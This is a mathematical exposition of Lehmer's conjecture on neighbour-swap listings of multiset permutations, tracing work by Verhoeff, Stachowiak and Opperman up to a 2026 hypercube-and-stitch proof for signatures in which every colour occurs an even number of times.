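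**Two odd multiplicities.** Here there are no stutters, and the list has to contain every arrangement without detours. Verhoeff sorts the rows by their last two objects. For (3,3), the construction gives this list of twenty:

| Last two objects | Arrangements, in order |
|---|---|
| 11 | 000111, 001011, 010011, 100011 |
| 01 or 10 | 100101, 100110, 010110, 001110, 001101, 010101, 011001, 101001, 110001, 110010, 101010, 011010 |
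| 00 | 011100, 101100, 110100, 111000 |

The induction supplies the lists for endings 11 and 00. The twelve rows between them are the six arrangements of (2,2), each followed by 01 and by 10. Although 0011 and 1100 are stutters, 001101 and 001110 are not, because their last domino is mixed, so the list has to include them as ordinary steps. It goes from 010110 to 001110, swaps the last two objects to reach 001101, and then moves to 010101. In one copy of (2,2), this would be a detour from 0101 to 0011 and back, but with two copies the list goes out and returns through different arrangements, as it does on the teeth of the combs.

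Longer rows need more care, because the route through the rows ending in 01 or 10 must start and finish at particular arrangements. Verhoeff sorts these rows again by the two objects before the last two. If those two objects are equal, the induction gives two identical cycles, one for each ending. A route can zigzag between the cycles and visit the shorter stutters, as in the (3,3) list. Each cycle has an even number of arrangements, so the zigzag returns to the cycle where it started.

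If the next two objects differ, there are four identical copies of a path. Verhoeff builds a single path through all four, starting and finishing at the required places, and merges the zigzag cycles into it at parallel edges. This completes the induction and proves Lehmer's conjecture for two colours.

### Stachowiak's theorem for more colours

Stachowiak approached the problem through partial orders. A *partial order* on a set of objects specifies, for some pairs, which object must come first. A *linear extension* is an ordering of all the objects that obeys these rules. Numbering the objects of each colour and requiring them to appear in numerical order turns a coloured row into a linear extension. Each colour then forms a *chain*, a set whose order is fixed, and no rule relates objects of different colours. The three arrangements of (2,1), for example, correspond to 0₁0₂1, 0₁10₂ and 10₁0₂.

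Ruskey (1992), in *Generating Linear Extensions of Posets by Transpositions*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for listing the orderings of a set of chains when any two objects may change places, provided each chain stays in order. ("Poset" is short for partially ordered set.) This restriction makes the exchanges stricter than the colour exchanges in Ko's algorithm. For example, going from 0011 to 0110 in one exchange would turn 0₁0₂1₁1₂ into 0₁1₂1₁0₂, with the two 1s in the wrong order. Swapping neighbours of different colours never causes this problem, but it allows far fewer moves.

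In the same year, Stachowiak extended the results to neighbour swaps. The main theorem is that G(S) has a Hamiltonian path exactly when the graph is a line or a point, or when at least two multiplicities are odd. Ko had already shown that no path exists otherwise, and Stachowiak constructed the paths.

The central lemma extends an existing list by adding a new colour. If a collection of more than two objects has an even number of arrangements and its graph has a Hamiltonian path, then adding one or more objects of a single new colour gives a collection whose graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. A Python implementation, documented as *Source code for core.stachowiak*, follows the paper lemma by lemma.

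Take Q to be three 0s and one 1. Its path is 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000. Divide this list into consecutive pairs, 0001 with 0010 and 0100 with 1000, and insert a single object 2 in every possible place. The rows that come from the pair 0001 and 0010 form the cycle

20001, 02001, 00201, 00021, 00012, 00102, 00120, 00210, 02010, 20010.

The 2 moves from left to right through 0001. The 0 and 1 that distinguish the pair then change places, and the 2 moves back through 0010. A final swap of the same 0 and 1 closes the cycle. The other pair gives

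20100, 02100, 01200, 01020, 01002, 10002, 10020, 10200, 12000, 21000.

We can merge the two cycles using 0010 and 0100, which are neighbouring members of different pairs. They differ by a swap of their second and third objects, which we can make while the 2 is at the front. The edge from 20010 to 02010 in one cycle is therefore parallel to the edge from 20100 to 02100 in the other. Merging the cycles at these edges gives a Hamiltonian cycle for all twenty arrangements of (3,1,1).

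The same merger works for any Q. Suppose two consecutive arrangements of Q belong to different pairs, and all the new objects stand in front of each. Moving the last new object past the first old one gives an edge in each of the two cycles. These edges are parallel unless the two arrangements differ by a swap of their first two objects, because the new object would then stand between those two. In that case the construction puts the new objects at the back instead. This works because Q has more than two objects, so a swap of the first two cannot also be a swap of the last two.

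The required edges are on the cycles, whichever cycles the construction chooses. When all the new objects are at one end, only two moves are possible within a pair. One takes a new object past its old neighbour, and the other swaps the two old objects that distinguish the pair, so a Hamiltonian cycle through the pair's arrangements must use both edges. Successive mergers also use different edges, because each cycle connects to the previous one through one member of its pair and to the next through the other.

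Finding a cycle for each pair is harder when there are several new objects. A single new object's possible places form a line, and the cycle goes out along one line and back along the other. With two new objects and two or more old ones, the possible places for a fixed order of the old objects form the graph of a two-colour signature. This graph may have no Hamiltonian path, but the cycle can move between two linked copies of it.

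The old objects outside the swapped pair keep their order, so the proof can treat them as if they had a single colour. Only the number of old objects on each side of the swapped pair and the number of new objects matter. Stachowiak's lemmas build cycles for all these combinations by another induction. This induction groups the arrangements by the number of new objects in front of the first old one, takes a cycle for the shorter row that remains in each group, and merges these cycles.

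Each round adds one colour and produces a Hamiltonian cycle, which can serve as the path for the next round. The cycle contains an even number of arrangements because it alternates between even and odd ones. In reverse, the construction removes colours from a signature until it reaches a collection with a known path.

*core package*, the documentation for the same Python code, lists the starting points. If any odd multiplicity is greater than 1, the program starts with the two colours that have the largest odd multiplicities and uses the two-colour path. If every odd multiplicity is 1 and there are at least three of them, it starts with the ringers' list for those objects. If there are exactly two such colours, they give only two objects, which is too few for the lemma, so the program includes a third colour, of even multiplicity 2k, from the start.

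The third starting point, (2k,1,1), has a Hamiltonian path but no cycle. The path first visits the two arrangements that start with 01 or 10 and end with all the objects of the third colour, then follows a cycle through the others. The construction can start from this path because the lemma requires only a path, so the exception disappears once there is a fourth colour. For instance, (2,1,1) has no Hamiltonian cycle, but (2,2,1,1), with 180 arrangements, has one.

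For two colours, the arrangements at the two ends of the graph still rule out a cycle through every arrangement. *On a long cycle in the graph of all linear extensions* (1995) concerns cycles that leave out some orderings of two chains.

### Why the method stops at the stutters

If at most one multiplicity is odd, Stachowiak's construction has no suitable Q to start from. Removing colours or objects does not produce one if Q still has at most one odd multiplicity. By Ko's result, such a Q has a Hamiltonian path only if its graph is a single point or a line. With an even number m of objects in one colour and a single object in another, the graph is a line of m + 1 arrangements. This number is odd, so the arrangements cannot be divided into pairs.

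One might try applying the method to the non-stutters alone, because they include equally many even and odd arrangements. For (2,2) they do come from a partial order, because 0101, 1001, 1010 and 0110 are exactly the arrangements in which the first 0 and the first 1 both precede the second 0 and the second 1.

This already fails for (3,2). A partial order would have to exclude the stutter 00110 while allowing the non-stutters 00011 and 01100. But in 00110 the first two 0s precede both 1s, as they do in 00011, and both 1s precede the last 0, as they do in 01100. Every pair of objects in 00110 is therefore in the same order as in one of these non-stutters, so any rule about which of two objects comes first that excludes 00110 also excludes a non-stutter.

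Stachowiak's insertion step also requires that the new objects can go anywhere among the old ones. The stutter condition restricts where they can go, in a way that depends on the positions of the dominoes as well as the order of the objects. Verhoeff concluded in 2017 that partial orders were the wrong description of the non-stutters, and suggested that some other structure might work instead.

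## The remaining case and the attempts on it up to 2024

After 2017, the open signatures were those with three or more colours, at most one of which occurs an odd number of times. The shortest are (2,2,1) and (2,2,2). A computer can find a Hamiltonian cycle through the non-stutters of small signatures like these, but a proof has to cover infinitely many signatures.

Verhoeff's 2017 article contains a partial result for all of them. The non-stutters always have a *disjoint cycle cover*, a set of separate cycles in which each non-stutter lies on exactly one cycle. Each non-stutter then has a next and a previous one, as on a Hamiltonian cycle, but following the steps may lead back to the start before all the non-stutters have been visited.

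### Splitting on the end of the row

If every multiplicity is even, Verhoeff groups the non-stutters by their last two objects. Suppose first that these are equal, say 00. The shorter row before them also has only even multiplicities, and it is a stutter exactly when the whole row is. Adding 00 to the end of every row in a cycle cover of the shorter non-stutters therefore gives a cycle cover of the non-stutters ending in 00. If the shorter rows have only two colours, the two-colour theorem gives a single cycle.

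Rows that end in two different objects, say 01 or 10, are never stutters. Removing one 0 and one 1 leaves a signature with exactly two odd multiplicities, so Stachowiak's theorem gives a Hamiltonian path through the shorter rows. A cycle can follow this path with 01 at the end of every row, swap the last two objects, return along the path with 10 at the end, and swap the last two again. The construction needs only a path, so it still works when the shorter rows have signature (2k,1,1), which has no cycle.

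If one multiplicity is odd, the last object has no domino partner, and Verhoeff sorts the arrangements by the colour of that object alone. When it has the odd colour, the objects before it have only even multiplicities, which is the case just treated. When it has any other colour, the objects before it have exactly two odd multiplicities, and Stachowiak's theorem usually gives a cycle. For (3,2,2), 84 of the 204 non-stutters end in 0, each preceded by a non-stutter of (2,2,2). Another 60 end in 1 and 60 in 2, each preceded by an arrangement with signature (3,2,1). The theorem fails to give a cycle only for signatures of the form (2k,2,1), which need a separate construction.

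### Six cycles for (2,2,2)

For (2,2,2), the endings with equal objects are 00, 11 and 22. Each leaves two objects of each of the other two colours, and the four non-stutters of these objects form a square. The endings with different objects form three pairs, 01 and 10, 02 and 20, and 12 and 21. Each pair leaves signature (2,1,1), which has twelve arrangements. Following the path through these twelve with one ending and returning along it with the other gives a cycle of 24. Together, the six cycles contain all 3 × 4 + 3 × 24 = 84 non-stutters.

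Each merger at parallel edges reduces the number of cycles by one, so five mergers are needed. They are easy to find if the cycles of 24 use the earlier path for (2,1,1), from 0012 to 2100, with its colours renamed to fit each ending. Swapping the fourth and fifth objects then turns each edge in the middle column of this table into the parallel edge on its right.

| Endings of the two cycles | Edge in the cycle of 4 | Edge in the cycle of 24 |
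|---|---|---|
| 00, and 01 or 10 | 212100 – 122100 | 212010 – 122010 |
| 11, and 01 or 10 | 202011 – 022011 | 202101 – 022101 |
| 11, and 12 or 21 | 020211 – 200211 | 020121 – 200121 |
| 22, and 12 or 21 | 010122 – 100122 | 010212 – 100212 |
| 22, and 02 or 20 | 101022 – 011022 | 101202 – 011202 |

No edge appears twice, so the five mergers do not interfere, and the result is a Hamiltonian cycle through all 84 non-stutters. The cycles can also be merged in other ways. In the 2017 article, Verhoeff counted 16 pairs of parallel edges between the six cycles, but the number depends on the path inside each cycle of 24.

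The number of cycles in the cover grows quickly with the number of colours. For (2,2,2,2), each of the four endings with two equal colours leaves (2,2,2) and contributes six cycles. Each of the six pairs of different colours contributes one cycle of 360 arrangements. The cover therefore has 30 cycles, and joining them into one takes 29 mergers.

### Why many parallel edges do not make a proof

Verhoeff found many parallel edges in experiments, and the 2017 article described the remaining work as "administrative details". The difficulty is that the two cycles must contain the parallel edges. In the example above we chose the path, so we knew its edges, but in general we know only that the cycles exist.

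For (3,2,2), one cycle has rows ending in 1 and another has rows ending in 2. A row from the first is one swap away from a row from the second only if they end in 21 and 12 and have the same first five objects. Those five objects have signature (3,1,1), whose graph has 20 arrangements and 28 edges, so there are 28 places where the cycles might be merged. A merger at any of these places requires both cycles to use the corresponding edge. Stachowiak's theorem guarantees that each cycle exists, but not that it uses any particular one of these edges.

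A Hamiltonian cycle uses only two edges at each arrangement, however many neighbours the arrangement has. Arrangements in longer rows with more colours tend to have more neighbours, so a given edge is more likely to be missing from the cycle. But the number of places where the two cycles could be merged grows much faster, which is why computer searches keep succeeding. A proof must still rule out that the two cycles have no suitable pair for some signature among the thousands that nobody has tried.

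The two-colour proof dealt with this by prescribing edges in advance. With more colours there are more cycles to join, and joining two cycles deletes an edge from each, possibly one needed for a longer row. The plan also uses Stachowiak's theorem at every length, so anyone following it has to prove a stronger version of the theorem, with prescribed edges, or find another way to determine which edges its cycles contain.

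### The signatures (2k,2,1)

In a row with 2k zeros, two 1s and one 2, removing a final 1 leaves a row of type (2k,1,1), whose graph has a Hamiltonian path but no Hamiltonian cycle. When all multiplicities are even, a second copy of the path makes it possible to return, but here there is only one copy. Verhoeff solved this in 2017 by taking one path through the rows ending in 1 and another through the rows ending in 0, chosen so that their ends are one swap apart.

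For (2,2,1) this can be done by hand. The rows ending in 1 form the path

12001, 21001, 20101, 20011, 02011, 00211, 00121, 01021, 10021, 10201, 01201, 02101.

Exchanging the colours 0 and 1 turns the path through the rows ending in 1 into a path through the rows ending in 0, which begins 02110, 20110 and finishes 10210, 12010. Swapping the last two objects takes 02101 to 02110 and 12010 to 12001, so the two paths join into a cycle of 24 rows. The other four non-stutters end in 2 and form a square. The edge between 01012 and 10012 in the square is parallel to the edge between 01021 and 10021 in the long cycle, and merging the two cycles at these edges gives a Hamiltonian cycle through all 28 non-stutters.

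For larger k the path through the rows ending in 0 is harder to build, because the row in front has signature (2k−1,2,1) and the path must run between two particular arrangements. Verhoeff split these rows again by their last one or two objects and built the path by induction, relying partly on drawings. The 2017 article did not name the edges for the final merger with the rows ending in 2. Verhoeff now calls that treatment a sketch and replaces it with a complete construction.

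An earlier bachelor's thesis that Verhoeff supervised, van Duijnhoven's *Generating all possible permutations with a minimal fixed restriction of any multiset* (2013), also gives a construction, one that does not use induction. So this family was the best understood part of the open case, although it includes only signatures with three colours, two of them with fixed multiplicities.

### The length of the shortest route

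Another of Verhoeff's bachelor's students approached the problem by studying the length of the route. A *covering walk* visits every point of a graph at least once and may repeat points. *Constructing shortest covering walks of neighbour-swap graphs* (2019) concerns the shortest such walks and also deals with the orderings permitted by a partial order.

Even and odd arrangements alternate, so a covering walk that returns to its start takes at least twice as many steps as there are even arrangements. For (2,2,2) this minimum is 96 steps, the length of the six-dancer routine. In general, twice the number of even arrangements equals the number of all arrangements plus the number of stutters. A Hamiltonian cycle through the non-stutters, with one detour added for each stutter, has exactly this length. Where such a cycle exists, the resulting walk is as short as possible, even if detours longer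 than the single step in Lehmer's rules are allowed.

### Opperman's thesis

In December 2024, Max Opperman completed a master's thesis at Eindhoven, *Proving Lehmer's conjecture*. The plan was to take Verhoeff's cycle cover and carry out the mergers for every signature. Opperman claims a proof of Verhoeff's sharper conjecture, and hence of Lehmer's, in the description of the accompanying Python code, *Permutation generation by neighbor-swaps*. The code also includes an algorithm by Lehmer for constructing routes, which Opperman says does not work for rows of more than seven objects.

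The program arranges the cycles in a chain and merges each with the next. When all multiplicities are even, *core.helper_operations package*, the documentation of the merging code, gives an order that begins with the endings 00, 01 or 10, 11, 12 or 21, and 22. The mergers in the table for (2,2,2) follow the same order. When one multiplicity is odd, the chain runs through the possible last colours. Separate functions give the edges for the mergers when the signature has zero, one or two odd multiplicities.

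Signatures with two odd multiplicities were already settled, but Opperman builds cycles for them again by merging shorter cycles at specified edges. This gives the stronger version of Stachowiak's theorem that the plan calls for. If the last object has one of the two odd colours, the row in front of it has only one odd multiplicity and may be a stutter. The cycle must still include the full row, which is not a stutter. The code therefore fixes the last two objects in this case and works the shorter stutters into a zigzag between parallel copies, as in the two-colour proof. *core package* also describes special constructions for (2k,1,1,1) and (2k,2,1,1). Removing one object from the first, or two from the second, can leave (2k,1,1), which has no cycle.

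If an intended edge is not on the cycle, the user can choose the program's "naive" option, which searches the finished cycles for any suitable parallel edges. This is a sensible way to get a cycle for one particular signature, and anyone can check the resulting list. It does not help with the general proof, which requires showing that the search always succeeds.

In 2026 Verhoeff rejected the claim of a complete proof, arguing that some of the edges needed for the mergers are not among those the thesis establishes. A footnote gives an example. Opperman needs a particular edge to be on a cycle and identifies it with an edge that a later section of the thesis guarantees. Verhoeff removes the last two objects from the arrangements at both edges. Those at the needed edge then end in a colour with an even multiplicity, while those at the guaranteed edge end in a colour with an odd multiplicity.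 Renaming the colours cannot turn one edge into the other, because it would have to match an even multiplicity with an odd one.

This is a gap in the proof, not a counterexample. The needed edge may well be on the cycle, or another pair of edges might work, but the guarantee the thesis cites establishes neither. Opperman had already reported a similar fault in the code, which stops with an error for (2,2,1,1,1) and (3,3,3,2) "because they use incorrect cross edges". Both signatures have three odd multiplicities, so Stachowiak's theorem covers them and the errors do not by themselves affect the open case. They do show that the prescribed edges were wrong for some signatures the program was meant to handle. Opperman still claims both proofs in the October 2025 version of the code's description, but that version predates Verhoeff's objection by almost a year.

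Verhoeff used no result from the thesis in the 2026 article. That year, however, Verhoeff returned with AI models to the general strategy of splitting on the last colours and prescribing edges for the mergers, and the resulting proof was almost 200 pages long.

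## The 2026 proof when every colour occurs an even number of times

The 2017 plan divided the non-stutters into large groups and relied on existence theorems for their cycles, so the edges in those cycles were unknown. Verhoeff's 2026 proof divides the non-stutters into much smaller groups, where a suitable cycle is easy to write down. This takes many more mergers, but each cycle can be chosen to contain the edges the mergers need. Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the two central ideas: the division into small groups and the pattern of mergers. Together they settle every signature with only even multiplicities, such as (2,2,2) or (4,2), without any earlier theorem about Hamiltonian cycles in neighbour-swap graphs.

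### Skeletons and hypercubes

If every multiplicity is even, the row has even length and consists entirely of dominoes. A neighbour swap is then either an *inside swap*, which exchanges the two objects of one domino, or an *across swap*, which exchanges the last object of a domino with the first object of the next.

An inside swap changes the order of the colours in a domino but not the colours themselves. The *skeleton* of an arrangement lists the two colours in each domino and ignores their order. For example, 01331022 consists of the dominoes 01, 33, 10 and 22, so its skeleton is 01/33/01/22. The other arrangements with this skeleton are 10331022, 01330122 and 10330122. Inside swaps connect all four in a square.

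In general, an arrangement with r mixed dominoes is one of 2ʳ arrangements with the same skeleton, because each mixed domino can stand either way round. We can think of the mixed dominoes as r two-way switches, and of an inside swap as flipping one switch. The graph of all settings of the r switches, with a line between any two settings that differ in exactly one switch, is the *hypercube* of *dimension* r. It is a single point for r = 0, a line with two ends for r = 1, a square for r = 2 and an ordinary cube for r = 3. A stutter has no mixed dominoes, so it forms a hypercube of dimension zero on its own.

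Across swaps always lead to a different hypercube. If two neighbouring dominoes read ab and cd, with b and c different, the swap turns them into ac and bd. The first domino contained a and b and now contains a and c, so the skeleton has changed. Every line of G(S) is therefore either an edge of one hypercube or a link between two.

All this holds for any row of even length. Even multiplicities add the fact that no hypercube has dimension one. This matters because a single line has no cycle to merge with anything. To see why it cannot occur, count the objects of a colour c. Each double of colour c contains two of them and each mixed domino with c in it contains one, so

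multiplicity of c = 2 × (number of doubles of c) + (number of mixed dominoes containing c).

If a colour c has even multiplicity, it is in an even number of mixed dominoes. Every row therefore has either no mixed dominoes or at least two, because if it had only one, each of that domino's colours would be in exactly one mixed domino. Once the stutters are gone, N(S) consists of squares, cubes and larger hypercubes, linked by across swaps. Odd multiplicities also allow hypercubes of dimension one. For example, in signature (3,1), only 0001 and 0010 have the skeleton 00/01.

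The hypercubes for (2,2,2) are easy to count. An arrangement with exactly one double has three choices for the double's colour and three for its place, and the other two dominoes must each contain both remaining colours, so there are nine squares. If all three dominoes are mixed, each colour must be in two of them, so they are 01, 02 and 12 in some order. The six orders give six cubes. The squares contain 36 arrangements and the cubes contain 48, which accounts for all 84 non-stutters. The same kind of count for (2,2,2,2) gives the right half of this table.

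| Mixed dominoes | Hypercubes in (2,2,2) | Arrangements | Hypercubes in (2,2,2,2) | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stutters) | 6 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 72 | 288 |
| 3 | 6 | 48 | 96 | 768 |
| 4 | – | – | 90 | 1,440 |

Verhoeff's 2017 cover had six cycles for (2,2,2) and 30 for (2,2,2,2). Using one cycle in each hypercube gives 15 and 258 cycles respectively, so joining them into a single cycle takes 14 and 257 mergers.

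### Going back and forth through a hypercube

The reflected Gray code, which Tang and Liu started from in 1973, lists all settings of a row of switches, flipping one switch at a time. Frank Gray, a physicist at Bell Labs, described it in a 1953 patent. In *Combinatorial Gray codes*, Mütze (2022) surveys the many codes that developed from the idea and notes that finding a Gray code for switches is the same as finding a Hamiltonian path or cycle in a hypercube.

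Gray's method doubles the list each time it adds a switch. Korsh, LaFollette and Lipschutz (2011), in *A Loopless Implementation of a Gray Code for Signed Permutations*, describe it as writing the old list forwards and then backwards, with the new switch off in the first half and on in the second. For three switches this gives

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100,

and one more flip returns to 000. The last digit changes at every other step. The cycle therefore uses all four of the cube's edges in that direction, while it uses only two edges in each of the others.

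The new proof needs cycles of this kind with one extra property. For any direction in a hypercube of dimension two or more, and any edge in a different direction, there is a Hamiltonian cycle that contains that edge and every edge in the first direction. Verhoeff calls it a boustrophedon cycle, after the ancient way of writing in which lines run alternately left to right and right to left.

A square has only one cycle, and it contains all four edges. In a larger hypercube, the setting of the switch for the chosen direction divides the points into two levels, each a hypercube with one dimension fewer. The extra edge lies on one of these levels. By induction, the smaller hypercube has a Hamiltonian cycle that uses the corresponding edge. The route in the larger hypercube follows this smaller cycle once, changing level at every point before taking the next step. Its steps along the smaller cycle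 therefore alternate between the two levels, and if it starts on the right level, it uses the extra edge. The smaller cycle has an even number of points, so the route changes level an even number of times and returns to its starting point.

For example, take the cube with skeleton 01/02/12, let the last domino give the chosen direction, and let the extra edge run from 010212 to 100212. The method gives

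010221, 010212, 100212, 100221, 102021, 102012, 012012, 012021.

Every other step swaps the last domino, the extra edge is the second step, and the step that closes the cycle swaps the middle domino.

A Hamiltonian cycle in a hypercube of dimension three or more cannot contain all the edges in two directions, because both of its edges at each point would be in those directions and it would close after four steps. So the mergers at any one hypercube have to be compatible with a cycle that contains all the edges in a single direction.

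### Stitches

To merge the cycles of two hypercubes, we need parallel edges, one on each cycle. We combine an across swap between two neighbouring dominoes with the inside swap of a mixed domino elsewhere in the row. These swaps involve four different positions, so they produce a square of arrangements, called a *stitch*.

In 01331022, for instance, we can swap the objects of the first domino, and we can swap the 0 and the 2 on either side of the boundary between the third and fourth. The stitch is

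01331022, 10331022, 10331202, 01331202.

Two sides of the stitch are inside swaps, one an edge of the square with skeleton 01/33/01/22 and the other an edge of the cube with skeleton 01/33/12/02. The remaining two sides are across swaps that connect these hypercubes. If each hypercube's cycle uses its side of the stitch, the two cycles can be merged using the across swaps as cross edges. None of the four arrangements is a stutter, because the first domino is mixed in all of them.

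Each hypercube can be drawn as a dot and each stitch as a line between two dots. To merge all the cycles, the stitches should form a *spanning tree*, which connects all the dots without any closed loop. Fifteen dots need exactly fourteen lines. Because there are no loops, each new stitch connects two cycles that are still separate. A stitch that completed a loop would have both its edges on the same cycle, and the exchange could cut that cycle in two.

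The stitches must also have no hypercube edge in common, because each merger deletes the hypercube edges it uses. Later mergers delete only edges inside hypercubes, so they don't remove the across swaps that earlier mergers added. Under these conditions, the mergers can happen in any order and produce a single Hamiltonian cycle.

The available cycles limit which stitches we can choose. In each hypercube, all the stitches should use edges in one direction, except that at most one may use an edge in another direction.

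### Families

The proof uses the direction of the rightmost mixed domino. The edges that swap this domino are called the *rungs* of the hypercube because they connect the two levels like the rungs of a ladder connect its sides.

The hypercubes then fall into *families*. All members of a family have the same two colours, a and b, in their rightmost mixed domino, and the same doubles, u, after it. The family's arrangements are those of the form t ab u or t ba u, where t is any arrangement of the remaining objects. For (2,2,2) the families are the six groups of the 2017 cycle cover, but each of the three larger groups, those with a mixed last domino, now divides into two squares and two cubes.

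We can connect the hypercubes of one family by working only with the shorter arrangements t. Suppose that an across swap changes t into t′. Then

t ab u, t ba u, t′ ba u, t′ ab u

is a stitch, and its two hypercube edges are rungs. Two *rung stitches* of this kind use the same rung exactly when the two swaps behind them involve the same t. So it is enough to find across swaps that connect all the hypercubes of the shorter arrangements in a tree and never touch the same arrangement twice. (Graph theorists call a set of edges with no shared ends a matching.)

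The shorter arrangements no longer have even multiplicities, because removing one a and one b leaves an odd number of each. The swaps must therefore exist for more general signatures than those the theorem covers.

### Non-touching swaps that form a tree

Verhoeff proves that every signature of even length, whatever its multiplicities, has a set of across swaps that connect all the hypercubes in a tree, with no arrangement belonging to two of the swaps. The tree includes any stutters. A stutter is the only arrangement in its hypercube, so it can belong to only one swap and must be at the tip of a branch.

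The proof is by induction on the number of dominoes. With a single domino there is only one hypercube, so there is nothing to connect. The arrangements of a longer row fall into blocks according to the colours of the last domino. Removing that domino from every arrangement in a block leaves all the arrangements of a signature with one domino fewer. By induction, these have a tree of non-touching swaps. Adding the domino back to the end of both arrangements in each swap gives a tree for the block.

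What remains is to connect the blocks, using across swaps that change the last domino. Call these swaps *bridges*, and let 0 and 1 be the two lowest-numbered colours in the row. The block whose last domino contains 0 and 1 is the centre, and every other block has one bridge that leads towards it:

- If the last domino contains 0 or 1 and a higher colour, the bridge leads to the centre.
- If it contains two different higher colours, the bridge leads to the block of 0 and the larger of the two.
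- If it is a double of colour c, the bridge leads to the block of 0 and c, or to the centre if c is 0.

Following the bridges from any block reaches the centre after at most two steps, so the blocks form a tree.

A row with one 0, one 1 and two 2s has four hypercubes, and each is its own block. Here are the bridges for this row.

| Last domino | Skeleton | Bridge | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 22/01 | – | – |
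| 0 and 2 | 12/02 | 2120 – 2210 | 22/01 |
| 1 and 2 | 02/12 | 2021 – 2201 | 22/01 |
| 2 and 2 | 01/22 | 1022 – 1202 | 12/02 |

The three swaps involve six different arrangements. They also give the three rung stitches for the family of (2,2,2) whose last domino contains 0 and 1. For example, the first bridge becomes the stitch 212001, 212010, 221010, 221001.

In longer rows, a bridge might touch one of the swaps that the induction has already placed inside a block. The proof has two ways to prevent this. The first is to choose the order in which we put back a mixed last domino. The swap 2120 – 2210 can become 212001 – 221001 or 212010 – 221010, and both connect the same two hypercubes. An across swap in the shorter row never moves that row's last object, so we can choose the order separately for each colour of that object. For example, in (2,2,2), the first arrangement of the bridge 012120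 – 012210 ends in 20, preceded by a 1. If we append 02 rather than 20 to both arrangements in every shorter swap whose arrangements end in 1, none of those swaps can touch the bridge.

This choice does not help at the other end of the same bridge. The bridge 012021 – 012201, from the block of 1 and 2, also arrives in the central block. It arrives at 0122 followed by 01, and the other bridge arrives at 0122 followed by 10, so both ways round of the last domino are taken. The row 0122 is still a good choice, because it isn't in any of the three swaps in the table. If we had used 1022, the swap 1022 – 1202 would have hit one of the bridges, whichever way round the last domino went. A block with a double at the end has the same difficulty, since a double looks the same both ways round.

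An arrangement is *free* if no swap in the tree touches it. At these difficult places, the proof attaches the bridge to a free arrangement of the shorter row, and that arrangement must end in a particular colour. To guarantee that one exists, Verhoeff adds to the induction statement the condition that, for every colour in the row, some arrangement ending in that colour is free.

The longer row must then satisfy the condition too. To get a free arrangement that ends in a colour z other than 0 and 1, we append 0z to a free arrangement t of the appropriate shorter row that ends in 1. No swap from the shorter tree involves the result, because t is free. Only one bridge ends in this block with a 1 before the last domino, and the domino there is z0, so the new arrangement is free. If z occurs at least three times, we can also append zz to a free t ending in z, because the bridge from the zz block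 starts at an arrangement with a different colour before zz. Similar arguments deal with 0 and 1, and the proof lists six cases in all. In the four-object example, the arrangements 1220, 0221 and 0122 are free and end in the three different colours.

Mütze notes that proving more than the theorem needs often makes a proof in this subject easier, because the induction hypothesis is then stronger too. Two examples are the condition on free arrangements and the extra edge in the cycles of the hypercubes.

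### Joining the families

The rung stitches connect the hypercubes within each family. To join the families, the proof starts from a *root family*, in which the last domino contains colours 0 and 1. Each of the other families has one stitch that connects it to a family closer to the root. These stitches never use rungs.

If doubles follow the rightmost mixed domino, the proof uses a *descent stitch*. The stitch starts from an arrangement in which the domino just before the rightmost mixed one contains the same two colours, such as 010122. Such an arrangement always exists, because even multiplicities leave at least two objects of each of these colours before the final doubles. An across swap between the rightmost mixed domino and the double after it gives 010212, so one fewer double now follows the rightmost mixed domino. The hypercube edges of the stitch swap the two entries of the domino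 that took no part in the across swap, here the first one. When either colour of the mixed domino could move into the double, the larger one is moved.

If the last domino is mixed but does not contain both 0 and 1, the proof uses a *root stitch*. Let the last domino's colours be a and b, with a < b, and let c be the lowest other colour. Choose an arrangement that begins with ab and ends with cc ba, with doubles in between. An across swap changes the ending to cb ca, and the hypercube edges swap the first domino. The new last domino contains c and a. If a is 0, then c is 1 and we are in the root family. Otherwise c is 0, so the last domino contains 0 and a, and we need at most one more root stitch to reach the root family.

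For (2,2,2) these rules give five connecting stitches. The two edges in each row of the table are parallel.

| Family | Edge in that family | Edge in the next family | Next family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1, then 22 | 010122 – 100122 | 010212 – 100212 | 1 and 2 last |
| 0 and 2, then 11 | 020211 – 200211 | 020121 – 200121 | 1 and 2 last |
| 1 and 2, then 00 | 121200 – 211200 | 121020 – 211020 | 0 and 2 last |
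| 0 and 2 last | 021120 – 201120 | 021210 – 201210 | 0 and 1 last |
| 1 and 2 last | 120021 – 210021 | 120201 – 210201 | 0 and 1 last |

The first three are descent stitches and the other two are root stitches. Each of the three larger families also has three rung stitches, so there are fourteen stitches for the fifteen hypercubes. The first two rows are among the mergers we found by hand for the 2017 cover.

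### Why no two stitches use the same edge

Rung stitches in the same hypercube use different rungs, because their corresponding swaps do not touch. The connecting stitches use no rungs, so they cannot interfere with the rung stitches. It remains to check that no hypercube has two connecting stitches, since the back-and-forth cycle guarantees only one extra edge.

Verhoeff does this by looking at the skeleton's rightmost mixed domino and the domino before it. At the start of a descent stitch, these two contain the same pair of colours. At the start of a root stitch, the earlier domino is a double in a third colour. At the far end of either kind, the two dominoes have exactly one colour in common. So the start of one connecting stitch is never in the same hypercube as the far end of another, and a descent stitch and a root stitch never start in the same hypercube. Two stitches of the same kind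 start in different families.

The skeleton at the far end also shows where the stitch came from. The colour common to the two dominoes is the colour of the double that the swap broke up, and their other colours are the pair in the starting family's rightmost mixed domino. Two different descent stitches therefore cannot share a far end, and neither can two different root stitches.

That leaves a descent stitch and a root stitch with the same far end, which the rule about moving the larger colour excludes. Without the rule, if the 1 rather than the 2 moved into the double in the third row of the table, the stitch would go from 122100 to 122010, which has the skeleton 12/02/01. The root stitch in the last row already ends in that cube, at 120201. The cube's cycle would then have to contain two prescribed edges that are not rungs.

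In each hypercube, we now choose a back-and-forth cycle in the direction of its rungs that passes through the edge of the connecting stitch, if there is one. The cycles then contain every edge the stitches require, no two stitches use the same edge, and the stitches form a spanning tree. Merging the cycles along this tree gives a Hamiltonian cycle of N(S) for every signature with at least two colours and only even multiplicities.

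The inductions in the proof of this *all-even theorem* build only the cycles inside hypercubes and the trees of swaps. They never extend a Hamiltonian cycle for a shorter row, so the proof avoids the question that held up the earlier attempts, whether a cycle from a previous stage contains a particular edge. The proof also requires no computer check of small cases.

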